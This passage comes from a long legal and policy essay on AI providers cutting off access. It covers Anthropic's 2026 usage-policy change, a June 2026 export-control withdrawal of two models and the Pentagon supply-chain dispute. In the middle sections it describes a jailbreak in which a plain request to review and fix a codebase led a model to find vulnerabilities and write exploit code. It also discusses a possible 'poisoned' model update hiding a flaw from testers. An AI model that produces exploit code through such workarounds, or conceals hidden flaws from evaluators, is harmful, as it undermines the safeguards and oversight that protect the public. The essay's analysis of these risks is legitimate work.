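Customers also have to keep up with new grounds for a cutoff. On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy, which took effect on 12 November. Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications, but one new rule forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models."

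This ground is unusual because it appears to protect the model rather than the public or Anthropic's business. Anthropic has said since 2025 that it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake. *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots* (Verona, 2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry, who rejected the idea on LinkedIn, writing that "you can't be cruel to numbers and maths".

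According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic intends the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction and the testing of models. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by having Claude end the conversation, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users under this rule. But the policy's general enforcement paragraph allows Anthropic to terminate access for any violation. The exemptions depend on a person's purpose, which a classifier would have to infer from the text, and a novelist drafting an abusive character's lines might look much like somebody enjoying the abuse.

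In a less noticed change that affects every customer, Anthropic lowered its threshold for acting, according to a comparison of the old and new policies in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The old policy applied "if we learn that you have violated" it, and the new one applies "if we suspect that you may have". Anthropic also added warnings and limits to its list of responses.

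The new wording may just be more accurate, since an automated flag was only ever grounds for suspicion. The milder responses are also an improvement, because an unsure provider can now warn someone first. For businesses, though, the policy does not fit well with the main contract, which requires a reasonable belief before a suspension. A suspended company would presumably argue that the stricter standard applies.

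The revision helps the freelance security tester somewhat. The policy now states that a blocked request "does not by itself indicate a violation", which partly addresses the worry that Anthropic's wide safety margin could lead to bans. It doesn't rule out treating fifty blocked requests as a sign of a violation. The freelancer can also apply to a Cyber Verification Program for adjusted filters, and the policy expressly allows testing with the system owner's permission.

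### What contract law adds

Courts can limit how a provider uses these clauses, though probably less than a banned customer would hope. California law governs the contracts of most customers outside Europe, and it adds a duty of good faith and fair dealing to every contract. This duty requires a company with discretion under a contract to use it honestly. If a provider disliked the flats firm's owner and invented a violation to justify a ban, the firm would have a strong claim. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), California's supreme court held that the duty could not forbid what a contract expressly permits, so it would do little for a customer that Anthropic dropped with 30 days' notice.

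California also refuses to enforce clauses that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful harm. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the same court applied this rule to clauses that only cap damages, but it left companies free to limit what they pay for an ordinary breach of contract. A false positive is normally a mistake, so a company in Belo's position would probably still recover little or nothing.

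Consumers in the European Union have better protection. Under a 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard clause does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The directive lists clauses that may be unfair, including those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so. A provider could easily show serious grounds for banning a scammer, but would struggle to show them for banning someone whose phone number happened to match another account's.

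The flats firm can't rely on that directive because the firm is a business. If it is based in the EU, Irish law governs its contract with Anthropic, but separate EU rules on giving reasons and handling complaints may help it more than contract law does.

### Electronic self-help

American lawyers were arguing about remote cutoffs long before companies sold access to language models. In 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon withheld payment from Logisticon, a small Californian firm, complaining that the firm's warehouse software didn't work properly. One night in October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software. Revlon said the shutdown stopped work at two main distribution centres and held up about $20 million of deliveries.

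Revlon sued Logisticon and accused it of extortion. Logisticon answered that it had only repossessed its property, as a lender might take back a car. The companies settled *Revlon v. Logisticon* out of court, so no judge decided who was right.

Lawyers call this kind of remedy electronic self-help, because the supplier enforces its own claim without going to court. Under the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law proposed to the American states in 1999, a supplier could disable software remotely only if the customer had separately agreed to that remedy. The supplier first had to give 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name someone the customer could contact. It could not go ahead if it had reason to know that the shutdown would seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest by affecting people outside the dispute. In some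 cases, a customer could recover wider business losses from a wrongful shutdown even if the contract excluded them.

Business customers still thought this gave suppliers too much power. In 2000 the drafters amended UCITA to forbid electronic self-help in mass-market contracts, and in 2002 they forbade it altogether. By then only Virginia and Maryland had adopted the act, and several other states had passed laws to shield their residents from it. The drafters stopped promoting it in 2003.

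UCITA would not have helped most users of hosted models. Its limits on self-help applied to software in the customer's possession. A separate section, on contracts for access to someone else's computers, let the supplier end access after a material breach, or whenever the contract permitted, with no 15-day wait. The drafters had some reason to treat the two cases differently, although the effect on a warehouse that can't ship is the same. Logisticon had to enter Revlon's computers, while Anthropic only has to stop answering requests on its own computers.

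The 15-day notice would suit a dispute over an unpaid bill, and it would have given Windsurf ten more days to prepare. It would have been far too long for the espionage group, which could steal a victim's data in a few hours. The bar on endangering the public is harder to apply to agents, because the 1999 rule covered only the danger from a shutdown, and leaving an agent running can also be dangerous. If a hospital's agent starts sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, the provider may endanger patients whether it halts the agent or leaves it running.

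## Shutdowns ordered by governments

A government can order a provider to cut people off, whatever the provider's contracts promise. Anthropic's business terms let it suspend access when the law prohibits providing it, so a customer who loses access because of a government order will probably recover nothing from Anthropic. The customer's protection then depends on the law behind the order, especially on what evidence the government needs and whether anyone can challenge the order.

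### Laws that require an off switch

California came close to requiring an off switch for the largest AI models. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and state in writing when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded, since no developer can switch those off.

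The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It mostly left the shutdown decision to the developer, although the state's attorney general could have gone to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, not by the risk of their uses.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut down their models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. Leaving out the shutdown duty makes little technical difference for a hosted model, because the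 provider can always refuse requests. But SB 1047 would also have made developers decide in advance what would justify a shutdown.

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Whoever puts such a system on the market must give human overseers a "stop" button or a similar way to halt it in a safe state. The deployer's staff control this function, not the company that hosts the model. Under the act as passed, the requirement would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like hiring software.

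The act treats general-purpose models such as Claude separately. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state its grounds, and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond unless the case is too urgent. The businesses that use the model have no right to a hearing.

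### Export controls on access to a model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, a much older kind of law, to bring about a worldwide model withdrawal. Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to impose these controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing.

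The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately without public consultation. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

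It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer in Berlin who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights or the source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls, and companies have widely relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed a new law to control such access. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

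### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strict filters and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security holes. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

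Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

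| Date (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export control letter |
| 12 June, by 10pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
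| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use |

For a few days after the 26 June decision, some organisations could access the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the one with strict filters. Officials were willing to trust particular users with the model's full abilities, but did not yet trust the filters that kept those abilities from everyone else. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time."

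### The government's reasons

The 12 June letter, which Lutnick signed, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Freifeld reported for Reuters that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. By both Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts, he did not explain the basis for this warning.

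Officials said more outside the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

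In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, about the order. Asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

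Some evidence supports his claim that the phone call was only part of the explanation. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that some weeks earlier the company had quickly cut off a single customer, a global telecommunications firm, at the government's request.

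The best argument for the order is that waiting could have done far more harm than acting. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with filters. The government could restore access to a withdrawn model within weeks, as it did, but could not take back an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service had already built. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

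### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's side disputes that it refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. It understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is ordinary work for people who defend software.

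After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence did not deny it any of the capabilities shown in the report, because a Chinese model already had them.

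These tests don't fully address the government's concern, because they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and an attacker might have used the same workaround to get more. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the workaround exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Both accounts can't be right, and which one is matters most for judging the order, because a workaround that found only minor flaws hardly justified an emergency withdrawal.

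The public evidence favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for Kessler, who had pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis behind the order. But Anthropic reported this at the end of a negotiation, when both sides wanted to present the matter as settled. Strong safeguards can also still have a dangerous gap.

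Officials reportedly began by demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan report that, according to many AI security experts, no current model has such safeguards. Anthropic had acknowledged this when it launched Fable 5. The government eventually accepted a filter that stops one known technique more than 99% of the time. Its original demand would have taken every capable model off the market if applied to the whole industry.

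Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that when a company keeps likening its product to a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The order allowed American citizens in the United States to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

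A payment card or network address suggests where someone lives but doesn't show their citizenship. Anthropic's identity checks, which began in April, had covered only some users, and even a government ID may not show whether the order applied to a user. An American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, and someone with an Indian passport may be a lawful permanent resident whom the order didn't cover.

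If 10 million users said they were American and 2% of them, or 200,000, were foreign nationals, a check that caught 99% of those foreign nationals would still miss 2,000. Anthropic could face a penalty for each one.

Agents make the problem harder because an API key identifies a company, not the people its agent serves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could extend to agents and internal tools that pass on requests from foreign staff. Even if the holiday flats firm were in Florida and employed only Americans, its agent would still answer emails from guests in Germany. Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of such firms to work out who was using their software.

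Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few organisations that employ only verified Americans, but arranging that in one evening, under threat of prosecution, would have been risky. On 26 June the government avoided the need for nationality checks by exempting the foreign employees of every organisation on the list, a change Anthropic could not have made itself. The threatened penalties are enough to explain why Anthropic chose a total withdrawal, although it also put more public pressure on officials than a partial one would have.

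The worldwide effect can't have completely surprised the government either, since hours earlier officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models altogether. Export law gave officials no obvious power over an American using American software at home, but they got the withdrawal anyway by using a rule about foreigners. The person in Ohio lost access because of a law that didn't apply to them, and there was no licence they could apply for.

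### What Anthropic agreed to

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which lifted the controls. It lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. The exact terms are secret. Depending on them, a security tester whom Anthropic wrongly flags could lose an account and also be reported to the government.

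Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for judging whether either had happened, and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic's own list is more detailed. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will assign staff to help the testers. It will also share significant jailbreaks quickly, show officials its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic says the list includes both existing work and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell which items it had to offer to get its models back.

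The arrangement is in tension with an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of new models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick nevertheless wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Refusing would have been risky, because Anthropic had just lost its best models for two weeks. Anthropic also kept consulting officials about which Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5 after it no longer needed a licence.

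### What the new filter cost users

Fable 5 was slightly worse when users regained access. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 until the company had refined the new classifier. It did not publish the classifier's false positive rate.

Even a low rate of false flags would matter for agents, which make many requests in one task. If the new filter wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless coding requests and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 500 such requests has about a 63% chance of at least one flag. After a flag, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, for about an hour, so a deployer could pay for a long Fable 5 run and get much of it from Opus 4.8.

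This burden falls mostly on defenders. By Anthropic's account, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the original filters had blocked out of caution. An attacker could get the same help from any of the eight other models. A programmer repairing a security hole could use them too, but had presumably chosen Fable 5 because it was better. On Anthropic's evidence, the filter did little for security, though it may still have been worth it if it was needed to restore everything else the model could do.

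### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's technique.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
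|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond what existing tools offer, even for experts | Low: weaker models could do the same | High: the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low: one narrow, borderline behaviour | High: the full range of cyber abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works in one or two tries with little skill | Unclear: an ordinary request, but harmless results | Unclear |
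| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Unclear | Possibly high: a suspicion that others had used it |

Amazon's technique may well have been easy to use and to find, because it was apparently a plain request to repair code, and researchers found it within days of the launch. It would then score high on two criteria even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

The result therefore depends on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic's proposal does not specify. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5 and the technique gets 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 4 for each of the others. The average is 2.5, which looks like a moderate threat. A better rule for triggering a cutoff would require a high score for capability gain before considering the other scores, because withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

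Even with that rule, the scale would not have settled the argument in June. If officials believed that the technique unlocked Mythos, they would have scored it 5 for capability gain, and Anthropic would have scored it 1. But both sides would at least have known what to test first. Someone could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several weaker models and compared the results, perhaps within a day. The tester should not work for Anthropic, which benefits from low scores, or for Amazon, which reported the flaw and also invests in Anthropic.

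The scale also measures only the jailbreak, so it can't show that withdrawing the model is the right response. A jailbreak could score 5 on every criterion and need only a filter, if the provider could install one within the hour. Officials would still have to consider how a cutoff would affect people who depend on the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately but doesn't commit to withdrawing the model.

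### Harm to customers

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits and employs developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that the company described the model as integral to building and running its platform.

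These are allegations in a complaint, and "existential" seems strong for the loss of a model that had been on sale for three days, especially since Legion could still use Opus 4.8. But a small company can rebuild a product around a much better model very quickly, and may have made promises to customers that depend on it. Legion blamed the government rather than Anthropic, which it said "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access," as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

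Other reports of harm are less specific. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but Nolan's report of his remarks doesn't name a hospital or describe any disrupted care. Axios reports that the loss of access set back the cyber defences of American allies. This is plausible, because Glasswing partners were using Mythos to find holes in their own software, and any they failed to find during those weeks stayed open to attackers.

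Some deployers may have lost their agents without having chosen Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig notes that some business software automatically adopts the newest model. A firm using such software could have been switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and found its agent broken on the morning of 13 June, even though its previous model was still available.

The model had been on sale for only three days, which limited the damage. O'Brien and colleagues had worried about withdrawals of models that many businesses depend on, but most businesses take longer than three days to become dependent on one. The same order six months later would have been much more disruptive.

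### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

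Neither export rule fits the shutdown well. A rule about China and Russia is a strange basis for cutting off users in Canada. Mayer Brown calls the shutdown's worldwide scope "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model does not release the technology behind it, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

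The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them, as Anthropic has often complained. The Harvard essay argues that this shouldn't make a conversation with a model an export. The deemed-export rule already excludes the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

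Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes an answer that explains how to build a cyber weapon. If the filters were too weak to stop such answers, officials could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. This theory seems stronger than the one that treats every chat as an export, but it depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and named no dangerous outputs.

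Legion asked the court to strike the order down for exceeding the government's powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so Legion got its model back, but the legal question remained unresolved for the next provider.

### A statutory process

Anthropic did not object to governments having this power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June Anthropic repeated that it wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

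The order met none of those tests well. BIS did not consult other departments, and Kessler told the House committee that it didn't have to, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licences. The department kept the letter secret until journalists obtained it. Officials told Axios that they saw no similar danger in other companies' models, which fed suspicions that they were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection.

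Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A law could require the department to answer these questions every time it issues such an order.

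Kessler did not favor more regulation. He told the committee that any company considering skipping the voluntary process now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. That threat may well encourage cooperation, but it also gives providers a reason to hide their weaknesses. Anthropic lost its two best models within two days of Amazon reporting a flaw, so the next company to find a jailbreak may hesitate to tell the government.

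Congress could let the Commerce secretary shut down a model immediately, but require the department to show the provider its evidence the next day and justify the order to a judge within a week. Under such a law, Fable 5 might still have gone offline on 12 June, but Anthropic could have presented its comparison with weaker models to an independent judge while the order was in force, instead of negotiating the model's return with the officials who had imposed the order.

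## Customers who fear being cut off

In March 2026 the US government, which was an Anthropic customer, called the company's possible control over Claude a threat to national security. Anthropic had not cut off the Pentagon, and it produced evidence that it couldn't. Three months later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

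In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

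On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government couldn't do without it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal supply-chain risk designations under two separate laws followed in early March.

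### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record link that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

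Anthropic answered with evidence about how the Pentagon runs Claude. Once Anthropic hands over a model, the Pentagon or its contractors operate it, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what anyone asks it. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained version, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test first. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The government offered nothing to rebut this. Almost none of the shutdown controls that a provider could use on the flats firm would work on the Pentagon.

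The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers then warned of a "poisoned" new version. That is a more serious technical worry, because training shapes a model's behaviour and testers can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. But it applies to every supplier of AI models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as its remaining complaint.

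### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in California. The law behind the first designation covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not an open refusal to agree to a contract term. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, as the law requires, even though it could have stopped buying Claude. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

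Officials' own conduct weakened their case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case depended on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition, which covers "any person" who may commit sabotage or similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

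Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the verbs their dictionary meanings, with "manipulate" meaning to arrange or control something skilfully and "deny" meaning to decline to allow it. So the definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One refusal that the government raised in California sounds less alarming in detail. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

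The majority responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no kill switch by noting that Anthropic influences Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A customer can protect itself from a bad update by keeping the old model, but it then falls behind everyone who upgrades. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could give notice after the exclusion instead of before. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic supports regulation of AI.

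Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires intentional subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers.

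The majority is right that losing a tool in the middle of an operation harms an army just as much when the supplier acted on principle, and that matters to any customer. But the majority's definition would fit almost any software company that limits how people use its product, so it does little to help officials decide which companies are dangerous. They could exclude one supplier and keep another with the same technical powers.

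The two rulings can stand together, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supports Anthropic's reading of the statute and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's words point to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation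 stays in force until the full court takes the case.

### Contractors and the June memo

The fear of losing Pentagon work affected companies that the designation barely covered. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the first designation still let contractors use Claude for other customers, and even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Yet Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. That may be sensible advice, since a firm that gets 90% of its revenue from the Pentagon has little to gain from testing how far an order goes.

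Anthropic told the appeals court in March that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges refused to suspend the designation during the case. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The government has also tried to remove suppliers' power to cut it off. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a presidential memo from June that requires suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. Ordinary customers have no such protection. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a supplier from repairing a dangerous fault until an official agreed.

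### Email, fuel and satellites

Customers worried about remote cutoffs before they used AI agents, and three disputes come up often. In each, the company contests part of the story or has not fully explained it.

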